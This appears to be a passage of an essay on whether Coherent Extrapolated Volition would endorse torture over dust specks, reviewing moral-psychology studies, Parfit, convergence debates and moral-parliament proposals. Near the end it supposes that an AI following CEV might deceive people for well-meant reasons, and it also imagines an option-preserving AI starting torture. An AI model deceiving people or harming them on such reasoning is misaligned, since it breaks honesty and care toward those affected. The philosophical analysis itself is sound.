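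*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies hurried people, gave them something to memorise, or tired them out first, for instance by depriving them of sleep. Others told them to think carefully. Overall, more thinking went with slightly more consequentialist judgements, as Greene predicted, but the effect was not statistically significant. It was also not significant when Rehren looked only at dilemmas like the footbridge, which are supposed to be the best test.

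This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the idea that a little more thought makes people utilitarian. However, many of the studies never checked whether they had changed how hard participants thought. Rehren also left out studies that asked which outcome people would prefer, which was Yudkowsky's question.

### Reflective people

Other studies compare people who are naturally more or less reflective. Their results at first look better for Greene. *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) describes many studies in which people who score well on the CRT and similar tests also give more utilitarian answers. These correlations have held up better than the experiments.

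But most of these studies asked only whether the sacrifice was acceptable, whereas a utilitarian thinks it is required. Edward Royzman and colleagues separated these judgements in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (2015). In their two studies, people with higher CRT scores were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29). They were no more likely to call it both permissible and required (−0.03 and −0.13).

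Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people are just more lenient. They asked people to judge short stories about minor but clear wrongs, with no competing considerations. In two studies, with 455 and 428 participants, the more reflective people judged these wrongs less harshly, and this leniency helped to explain why they also tolerated the sacrifices. Earlier work had found that reflective people are also less likely to condemn someone for keeping money that could have helped strangers, whereas a growing commitment to utilitarianism should have made them more likely to.

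If extrapolation made people lenient in this way, fewer would object strongly to the torture, but few would insist on it, so the AI would still lack a clear instruction.

It is also unclear what the puzzles measure. *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment* (Baron, Scott and colleagues, 2015) found that puzzles without a tempting wrong answer can predict utilitarian judgements as well as puzzles with one, so the correlation may have little to do with overriding a first reaction. *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* (Byrd and Conway, 2019) found that performance on arithmetic puzzles correlated with utilitarian tendencies, while performance on logic puzzles correlated with both utilitarian and deontological tendencies.

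The only evidence here about adding up small harms comes from Kneer and Viehoff, who also gave their first group of participants a questionnaire about thinking styles. How much participants enjoyed effortful thinking had a correlation of 0.00 with how often they said that no number of milder cases would be enough. For how much they trusted their intuitions, the correlation was 0.03. With only 77 participants, the study could easily have missed a link as weak as the ones Royzman found. Kneer and Viehoff also cite 2021 work by Kneer and others, in which encouraging people to reflect made no relevant difference to their judgements about philosophers' thought experiments. That work tested experimental philosophy in general, so it is only indirect evidence about torture and specks.

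### Veils and reasons

Telling someone to think harder doesn't specify what they should think about. When experimenters have been more specific, they have found clearer effects, but the effects go in different directions.

Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) asked people to reason from behind a veil of ignorance before making a moral judgement. In the footbridge case, participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved and said what they would want to happen. They then judged the ordinary version. Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, people who had done this exercise gave more utilitarian answers than people who had not. The effect also appeared in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a choice between charities with real money at stake. The researchers tested and ruled out other explanations, such as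 that any exercise in taking someone else's perspective would have the same effect.

This is good evidence that an argument people find fair can move them towards utilitarian verdicts. However, the experimenters gave participants Harsanyi's veil, not Rawls's, so the results don't show which one an extrapolated person would choose. The gamble is also much easier to accept when it saves the lives of five of the six people than when it only spares people a speck.

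In *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, the psychologists Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) tried a different instruction. They told some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their gut. In the first experiment, 165 people judged 48 dilemmas. The two groups gave nearly the same answers on the dilemmas built like the trolley cases.

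For the other dilemmas, Ng and colleagues had written four versions of each story, in which the action did either more good than harm or the reverse, and a moral norm either forbade the action or called for it. This let them measure separately how closely people's answers followed the consequences and how closely they followed the norm, which isn't possible with the usual dilemmas. In all three of their experiments, thinking about reasons made people follow norms more closely but had no consistent effect on how closely they followed consequences. The third experiment included a group who took time to think about their intuitions, so the effect wasn't due only to thinking for longer.

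This is a problem for the view that deontological verdicts are unreflective. Giving reasons to other people is a large part of moral reflection, and people who had grown up together, as CEV imagines, would presumably do a lot of it. But what Ng and colleagues call sensitivity to norms is a pattern in people's answers. Someone can show it without believing in deontology, and it doesn't show whether they think enough tiny harms, such as dust specks, can outweigh a serious one.

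### Order effects among philosophers

Professional philosophers are the nearest thing we have to people who have reflected on moral questions for a long time. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested whether this reflection had made their judgements more stable. They gave moral dilemmas, including trolley cases, to more than 300 philosophers and to comparison groups of other academics and non-academics, and varied the order of the cases. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It even changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect.

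Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second study in 2015, with 2,686 participants by Rehren's count. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. Order effects were no smaller in this group. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or expertise on the issue were as susceptible as the rest.

Philosophers' judgements are still related to the theories they hold. In data Conway reports from 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, consequentialists endorsed sacrificing one person to save others more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. But if the order of two short scenarios can change which principle an expert endorses, the order in which an extrapolated person encounters the arguments could matter too.

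### One more acre of rainforest

Extrapolation also has to deal with judgements that don't fit together. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, found a good example. They asked 380 people to choose between two plans for feeding the hungry, and assigned each person to one of two versions:

- **Harm avoidable:** Plan A feeds 100 families and destroys no rainforest. Plan B feeds 500 families and destroys one acre.
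- **Harm unavoidable:** Plan A feeds 100 families and destroys one acre. Plan B feeds 500 families and destroys two acres.

In both versions, Plan B feeds 400 more families than the alternative but damages one more acre. When people could avoid doing any damage, 46.1% chose Plan B, compared with 78.4% when they couldn't. People were randomly assigned to a version, so about a third would probably have answered differently had they seen the other one.

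The first acre of an untouched forest may be worth more than the second, but a similar difference in value doesn't explain the results of a trolley experiment in the same paper. Only 25.5% of people would push someone off a bridge to save three others. But when they had to push at least one person, 38.6% would push a second to save two more. People were more willing to kill the second person even though this saved fewer lives, and few people would think the second victim's life is worth less than the first's.

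A consistent person could destroy the extra acre of rainforest in both versions, which is the more utilitarian answer, or in neither. Which answer reflection would favour depends on why people answer as they do. Perhaps they care too much about not doing harm themselves, in which case more thought should make them readier to destroy the first acre. Berman and Kupor suggest instead that people who have to break a principle want the violation to be worth it, much as people keep spending on a failing project to justify what they have already spent. If so, the mistake is in the second version, and more thought should make people protect the second acre.

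A third possibility is to keep both answers and defend the difference. Someone might hold that doing no damage at all has a special value, which disappears once losing an acre is unavoidable. Nelkin and colleagues take a similar view of one of their own results. When people rated two plans separately, they were equally confident in killing one bystander for certain and in imposing a 25% chance of killing four. When they had to choose between the plans, they preferred to spread the risk. Nelkin and colleagues see no contradiction in this, because each plan had a different alternative when people had to choose between the two.

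Berman and Kupor's last study shows how hard it can be to tell which principle people really hold. They asked 396 people whether cutting down rainforest trees could ever be acceptable, and 76.2% said it could not, however great the benefits. The same people then faced both kinds of choice, this time about building water-treatment plants. Of those who had said cutting down trees was never acceptable, 42.0% chose to fell an acre they could have spared, and 67.1% did so when some felling was unavoidable.

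Some people who say in a survey that no number of cysts could outweigh a life may be no more absolute than this. Anyone carrying out the extrapolation would have to decide whether to trust the principle they stated or the choice they made. Trusting the principle would lead towards something like lexical priority, while trusting the choice would lead towards trade-offs.

### Minutes of reflection and years of it

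In most of these experiments, people reflected alone for seconds or minutes and learned nothing new. Such reflection can only reveal what Yudkowsky would call wishes at a short distance, not what people would think after a long education or decades of argument with people who disagree. Small effects also may not grow in proportion to the amount of reflection. If solving three puzzles raises a rating by a tenth of a point, solving three thousand would not necessarily raise everyone's rating to the top of the scale.

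Short experiments are better at testing claims about how people think now, and they can directly test whether people become more utilitarian whenever they stop to think. They have not established that this happens. The prediction that idealised people will be utilitarians could still be true, but it would need other support.

The second experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene comes a little closer to CEV's conditions, because it gave people an argument as well as time. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, without hurting anybody. Some then read a strong defence of the couple, which explained our disgust at incest by its evolutionary origins, and others read a weak one. The strong defence was more persuasive, but only when people had to wait before answering. So learning where an intuition came from can change a moral judgement, at least when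 people have time to take it in. But the couple's behaviour was harmless, so people could stop condemning it without taking any view about adding up harms.

Exposure to arguments alone often isn't enough to change people's moral judgements. Ng and colleagues describe a series of studies in which people judged a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, the option they had rejected, or both. They rarely changed their minds. An extrapolated person is supposed to be better at evaluating arguments than we are, but the designers of the extrapolation would have to specify how much better, and which arguments would then change that person's mind.

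## Whether extrapolation yields one theory, several or none

CEV can work without a shared moral theory because it leaves disputed matters alone. But it could produce a utilitarian theory only if most extrapolated people ended up close to utilitarianism and few strongly objected. Philosophers who believe in moral truth often expect this kind of agreement on some moral view, though not necessarily on utilitarianism.

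### Moral truth and the record of agreement

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people who reflect well might agree about ethics for the same reason that careful surveyors agree about the height of a hill. The philosopher Michael Smith offered a version of this argument in 1994. As Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, sets it out, Smith reasons as follows:

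1. Moral debate has tended to bring people's views closer together.
2. So rational, fully informed people would probably resolve the disagreements that remain.
3. The best explanation is that there are moral facts independent of our minds, which humans can discover.

A forecast about extrapolated people needs only the second step. Hassan objects that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to good reasoning. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries likewise gave up the slave trade under pressure from Britain.

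Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that anyone raised on modern values will see history as progress towards them. A total utilitarian, who counts the happiness of additional people as a gain, has reason to rate that history less highly, because the shift to small families may have been an enormous loss. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the country would now have more than a billion people.

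Even where the progress is real, it doesn't favour utilitarianism in particular. Kantians and contractualists welcome the abolition of slavery as much as utilitarians do.

### Parfit's Triple Theory

Derek Parfit tried to show that the main moral theories agree once we improve them. In *On What Matters* (2011) he compared three:

- **Kantian contractualism:** everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
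- **Scanlon's contractualism:** everyone ought to follow the principles that no one could reasonably reject.
- **Rule consequentialism:** everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

His argument from the Kantian theory to rule consequentialism runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
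2. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
3. From an impartial point of view, everyone has most reason to choose those principles.
4. Nobody has other reasons, such as the cost to themselves, that decisively outweigh this impartial reason.
5. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

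Scanlon's theory then supports the same principles as the other two. If there is somebody who couldn't rationally choose each alternative to the best principles, that person has a strong objection to it, and Parfit argued that nobody has an equally strong objection to the best principles. He concluded that the three traditions were "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

Parfit's theory judges principles, unlike act utilitarianism, which tells each person to do whatever produces the most welfare. If everyone accepted a principle that let surgeons kill one patient to save five, people would be afraid to go to hospital, so the best principles forbid such killings. "Best" here means what everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view, rather than what contains the most welfare. Someone might think that this includes fairness, or that it rules out torture for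 the sake of trivial benefits.

Parfit's argument therefore doesn't settle the specks case. Someone who thinks the torture is the worse outcome will say the best principles forbid it. Someone who thinks the specks are the worse outcome must still defend the fourth premise. Parfit thought a person could rationally give up their life to save several strangers, but it is much harder to believe that a person could rationally choose fifty years of torture to spare strangers a speck each.

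To secure this agreement, Parfit wanted Scanlon to drop the rule that people may object only on their own behalf, but that rule is why Scanlon's theory rejects the torture. In a commentary published with the book, the philosopher Susan Wolf doubted that the three traditions are converging on a single theory. In her view, each may have found something of value, and these values may conflict.

In the second volume, Parfit also claimed that we would have similar moral beliefs if we all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. These conditions are close to CEV's. He admitted that if this claim were false, he would have to doubt that there are moral truths of the kind he believed in. So the claim is partly a hope, though he defended it by arguing that many apparent moral disagreements have other sources.

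### Moorhouse and MacAskill against convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, even if nothing goes badly wrong first. They call this outcome "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence.

Present agreement may be weak evidence that people's extrapolated preferences would converge. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, and a preference theorist, who thinks only satisfied preferences matter, will both want to cure malaria. With much better technology, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the preference theorist would consider a poor life because it contains hardly any preferences.

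People have also reflected very little so far. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest modelling reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection would take them twice as far apart.

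This model illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because it leaves out the pull towards a common point that realists believe in. If every step leaned even slightly towards the same spot, the walkers would stay within a limited distance of one another however long they walked. Whether people's views diverge therefore depends on whether anything draws them together, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separately under realism and anti-realism.

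If moral realism is true, the correct view might strike most people as alien, and they might not want to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. If these beliefs do, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. Otherwise, people may learn the truth and carry on as before.

The second possibility matters for CEV, which acts on what extrapolated people want. They could all come to believe that the torture is right and still not want it, and CEV would then not carry it out. People also get some say over how far the extrapolation goes, because Yudkowsky's definition includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine you choosing a birthday present for your partner while suspecting that, after countless years of reflection, you would no longer give your partner's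 interests any special weight. You might well buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would see their idealised self as an undesirably alien creature, and anyone who did could ask for a shorter extrapolation.

If anti-realism is true, there are no moral facts independent of what people value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for people to converge on the same moral view. To do so, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet, and on which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. People reflecting on their values also have to choose how to resolve their inconsistencies, how much weight to give a simple theory over a strong intuition, and how far from their present views they are willing to move. Correcting factual and logical mistakes doesn't answer these questions.

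### Replies and how much agreement is needed

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a forum discussion of the essay, a reader called OscarD suggested that richer, happier people have more time and energy to think about ethics. Moorhouse replied that even for the very rich, ethics competes with other ways to spend free time. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

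OscarD also thought that a few people who seek moral truth could gradually persuade everyone else. Moorhouse worried that bad views may spread more easily than good ones, even among people who reason well. OscarD answered that even a weak tendency towards the truth would have an effect unless true views spread less easily than false ones. He added that simple ideas might spread best, and that total utilitarianism might be a simple approximation of a messier truth. If he is right, extrapolated people could settle on utilitarianism partly because it is easy to remember and pass on, which would be a poor reason to trust it.

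Others expect that reflection would lead people to care about one another getting what they want, which would bring their aims closer together even if there are no moral facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend for ever. By the end of a very long reflection, both people might have changed beyond recognition.

A more important reply is that CEV needs much less agreement than they require. They assume that a future must get many things right to achieve most of its possible value, so even small disagreements could lose much of that value. To reach a verdict on the specks, people only have to agree on which of two outcomes to choose. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of pleasure will still both choose the torture, and a Kantian and a contractualist can agree to reject it. *The goal should be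 to cause the future to be great*, an online discussion, makes a similar point with easier cases. It predicts a lot of convergence on whether involuntary slavery is bad and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and argues that CEV can leave the second kind of question to individuals.

As with slavery, people can't each have their own answer to the specks case. But careful people disagree about the specks case even after hearing the main arguments, which isn't true of slavery, so the examples in which convergence looks most likely don't tell us much about it.

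### Disagreement without a mistake

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that people share a hidden objective that reflection would uncover. They think CEV treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that our best selves would reject. On their view, some disagreements about values are fundamental, and societies hold together anyway because they have laws, courts, legislatures and informal norms for managing conflict.

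The political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes the detailed, "thick" morality of a particular culture from a "thin" morality that everyone might share. People don't experience the thin part as the core of their morality. They feel violations of local custom as strongly as violations of shared rules, and often can't tell which of their rules other cultures share. A morality that pleased everybody would have to be very thin, if it existed at all.

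Communities also differ in which arguments they accept. Many distrust any argument that depends on a long chain of hypothetical steps, partly because such a chain can easily hide self-serving reasoning. Someone from such a community might understand the spectrum argument perfectly and still think it has too many steps to be a good way to decide whether to torture anyone. We would need a standard of good thinking that they had reason to accept before we could say that they were thinking badly.

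*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), a later paper from the same group, calls the opposing assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". According to this axiom, rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias will settle on one correct set of beliefs and values. The paper compares it to the parallel postulate in geometry, which mathematicians can accept or replace without contradicting the other axioms. If the comparison holds, we cannot derive convergence from the rest of what we know about rationality.

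This is a good objection to predicting that CEV will produce one theory, but a weaker one to CEV itself, which Yudkowsky designed to act only where wishes cohere. Leibo and colleagues also discuss a story from his 2004 paper. Religious fundamentalists who are about to complete the first superintelligent AI imagine that an atheist had built it instead. Each side looks for arguments that would persuade the other not to impose its own morality, and both end up refraining. Leibo and colleagues read this as the discovery of a single shared volition. But the two sides could agree not to impose their views while still disagreeing about God, abortion and nearly everything else. Such an agreement is closer to a truce, which is the sort of arrangement they recommend in their own theory.

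### Two people and the same arguments

People who start with the same beliefs and hear the same arguments could still end up disagreeing if they hear the arguments in a different order. Ruth and Tom, for example, might both start with no settled view about adding up harms.

Ruth hears the spectrum argument first. She accepts each small step and the transitivity of "worse than", and concludes that enough specks are worse than the torture. When someone later describes the torture to her in detail, she is horrified, but she keeps her conclusion because she already has a theory on which she shouldn't trust her feelings about large numbers.

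Tom considers the torture case first. He decides that nobody may torture a person to spare others a trivial discomfort, however many others there are, and he comes to see this as one of the clearest things he knows. When he later meets the spectrum argument, he too keeps his conclusion. He reasons that one of the argument's steps must be false, and he finds vague thresholds easier to believe in than a duty to torture.

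Both now know all the arguments, and neither has contradicted themselves. Ideal reasoners couldn't differ in this way if each argument had a fixed strength, because multiplying the odds by the same factors gives the same result in any order. Suppose both start with even odds that enough specks are worse than the torture, the spectrum argument multiplies those odds by 4, and thinking about the torture divides them by 4. Both end at even odds, whichever comes first.

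But suppose an argument moves people less when it conflicts with a view they have already formed, so that it changes the odds by a factor of 2 instead of 4.

| | First argument | Second argument | Final probability that enough specks are worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Spectrum: odds rise to 4 to 1 | Torture: odds fall to 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Tom | Torture: odds fall to 1 to 4 | Spectrum: odds rise to 1 to 2 | 33% |

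Some of this effect is probably bias, like the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers, and the extrapolation could remove that part. But it is reasonable to judge a premise partly by how well it fits your other beliefs, and Ruth and Tom have different beliefs by the time they hear the second argument. To remove the effect entirely, the designers would have to decide how strong each argument is, and that would largely decide the verdict.

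They could instead run the extrapolation many times with the arguments in different orders. If Tom rejected the torture in nearly every run, his view would be stable. If his verdict changed with the order, there might be no fact about what he would want, only about what he would want after hearing the arguments in a particular order. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral anti-realism, would call such values under-defined. CEV gives little weight to wishes it can't predict, so a population of such people would give it no instruction about the torture.

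### Whose preferences, and how to extrapolate them

Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is reducing suffering, argued in his critique of *CEV* that the designers settle the outcome before the extrapolation begins, by choosing whose minds to include and which of astronomically many ways to extrapolate them. Humans have many stray intuitions left over from evolution and upbringing, and a procedure that happened to emphasise different ones could reach a completely different result. Tomasik also doubted that reflection would remove the conflicts between people. Among non-religious people who have thought long and hard about abortion, some still oppose it and others don't.

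One commenter replied that the output isn't wholly arbitrary, since fewer value systems could come out of CEV than are possible in principle. Another answered that, whatever values a group holds, applying CEV to that group alone would probably return them. The second commenter seems right about small, like-minded groups, so the result depends heavily on whose preferences are extrapolated.

If we extrapolated the preferences of one country, its people would at least share many laws, customs and ways of arguing. Most people in the British survey discussed earlier said that no number of sore nails could outweigh saving lives. If extrapolation left that view intact, the extrapolated British preferences would probably be against the torture. People in a country with a different history might have other convictions, and a group of Yudkowsky's readers would very likely be more divided about the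 specks.

Including all humans brings in every culture's thick morality. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that, over forty years, values in Western countries had moved away from those in much of the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and euthanasia. This doesn't show what either group would think after reflection. But a larger and more varied population is likely to contain more strong objectors to any given proposal, so CEV would probably do less on its behalf. The size of each group also matters. Tomasik asked whether the designers would correct for the many Catholics who exist because their religion discouraged birth control, and a commenter pointed out that people could gain influence by cloning themselves.

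Including animals would change the result in another way, because they presumably have no views about whether strangers should be tortured. Under a sum, only their own discomfort would count. On the earlier numbers, each speck counts as −0.000001, and each of eight billion humans objects to the torture with a strength of 1. The torture then totals about −8 billion, and specks for the humans alone total −8,000. Adding ten trillion other vertebrates brings the speck total to about −10 million, so the specks are still the better outcome under the sum. Adding the world's insects, which one common estimate puts at ten quintillion (10^19), brings the speck total to about −10 trillion, which makes the torture the better outcome. This would be true even if a speck mattered only a thousandth as much to an insect as to a person.

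Few people would accept that the insects should decide this, but a utilitarian who thinks insects can suffer has no obvious reason to leave them out. The insects would make much less difference under CEV's agreement rule, because eight billion people would still object strongly enough to block the torture.

In 2013 and 2014, Tomasik became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems. He remained apprehensive about what CEV might conclude, but thought that cooperation means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing. This case for compromise doesn't answer his argument about arbitrary choices, but it gives people a reason to accept a population that nobody would have chosen purely for their own benefit.

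### Doing nothing

If extrapolated people remain divided about the torture, CEV's first answer is to stay out of the matter. The obvious objection is that staying out also has consequences, and some people will like them better than others do. Who benefits depends on what would happen without the AI:

| Situation | If the AI does nothing | Who prefers this |
|---|---|---|
| The specks are coming, and the AI can stop them only by torturing someone | Everyone gets a speck | Those who reject the torture |
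| Someone is being tortured, and the AI can stop it only by causing the specks | The torture continues | Those who think the specks are worse |
| Both the agony and the specks are coming, and the AI can prevent only one | Both happen | Nobody |

In the third situation, both sides agree that the AI should prevent one of the two harms and disagree only about which. Both would prefer even a coin toss to inaction, so an AI that did nothing because of their disagreement would be acting against what both sides want.

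The second situation is the hardest for defenders of inaction. CEV makes it easier to block an action than to start one, so it would let an ongoing torture continue if enough people objected to what ending it would require. People might agree in advance on a better default, such as stopping any torture while the dispute continues. But those who think the specks are worse would have to agree too, which would mean accepting that they lose every such case until the dispute ends.

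And when the AI itself must either torture someone or cause the specks, it has no way to stay out.

### Keeping the options open

The AI could also try to delay the decision until people had thought for longer. If it could hold back the specks without hurting anyone, both sides would have good reason to agree to wait, since they would lose little and either choice would still be available later.

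Delay is less attractive when somebody is already suffering. If humanity took ten years to decide, the person being tortured would have lost ten of the fifty years at issue. Torture can also be stopped partway, while a speck is over in a moment, so an AI that cared only about keeping its options open might start the torture and wait to see whether people changed their minds. Anyone who rejects the torture would say that by then the AI had already done what they objected to. A policy of keeping options open therefore needs a rule for which losses count as closing an option, and people who disagree about the specks will disagree about that too.

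### A moral parliament

A third possibility is to give each theory a share of influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that someone unsure which moral theory is true could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. If extrapolated people disagreed, the seats could instead reflect how many of them held each theory.

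Suppose 40 delegates add up harms without limit and 60 don't. If the specks case is the only item on the agenda, the 60 win and the AI rejects the torture. With many items, the delegates can trade votes. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's small-scale example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary values might keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians get the other galaxies, and each group would think the result almost as good as possible.

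Vote trading works badly on the specks case as Yudkowsky wrote it. The 40 who favour the torture would give up everything else on the agenda to prevent 3^^^3 specks, because they think nothing else matters nearly as much. Absolute deontologists wouldn't trade their votes for anything. A compromise of twenty-five years of torture would satisfy neither side, and those who reject the torture would see a lottery that gave it a 40% chance as a 40% chance of a monstrous wrong.

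It works much better on realistic choices. No actual AI will be able to spare 3^^^3 people a speck, so the 40 would give up very little by accepting a ban on torture. They might accept it in return for more spending on headaches and other minor ailments, and the two sides could live under the same rules without settling their dispute. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who could be confident of getting a future they consider great because others would have to give up little to provide it, and he calls such views "not totally doomed". People who mainly want nobody to be tortured seem to be in this position.

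But bargaining also rewards threats. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Someone who gives torture lexical priority over lesser harms would be especially easy to exploit, because they would give up any number of smaller things to prevent a credible threat to torture one person from being carried out. A parliament would need rules against such threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that people with different values could agree on stable ones.

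Choosing the procedure early might help. Nobody yet knows what they would believe after long reflection, so people may be more willing to accept fair rules now than once they know which side they are on. They would still have to agree on who gets seats, which again raises the question about animals.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose an approach that depends less on agreement. AI would observe a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and respect for law, even if idealised people would prefer otherwise. For example, if CEV found that humanity would endorse some well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, whereas theirs would not. Their minimum contains no separate ban on torture. Designers could add one, and it would decide the specks case whatever the extrapolated people thought, but the designers would then be relying on their own moral judgement,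 which CEV was meant to avoid.
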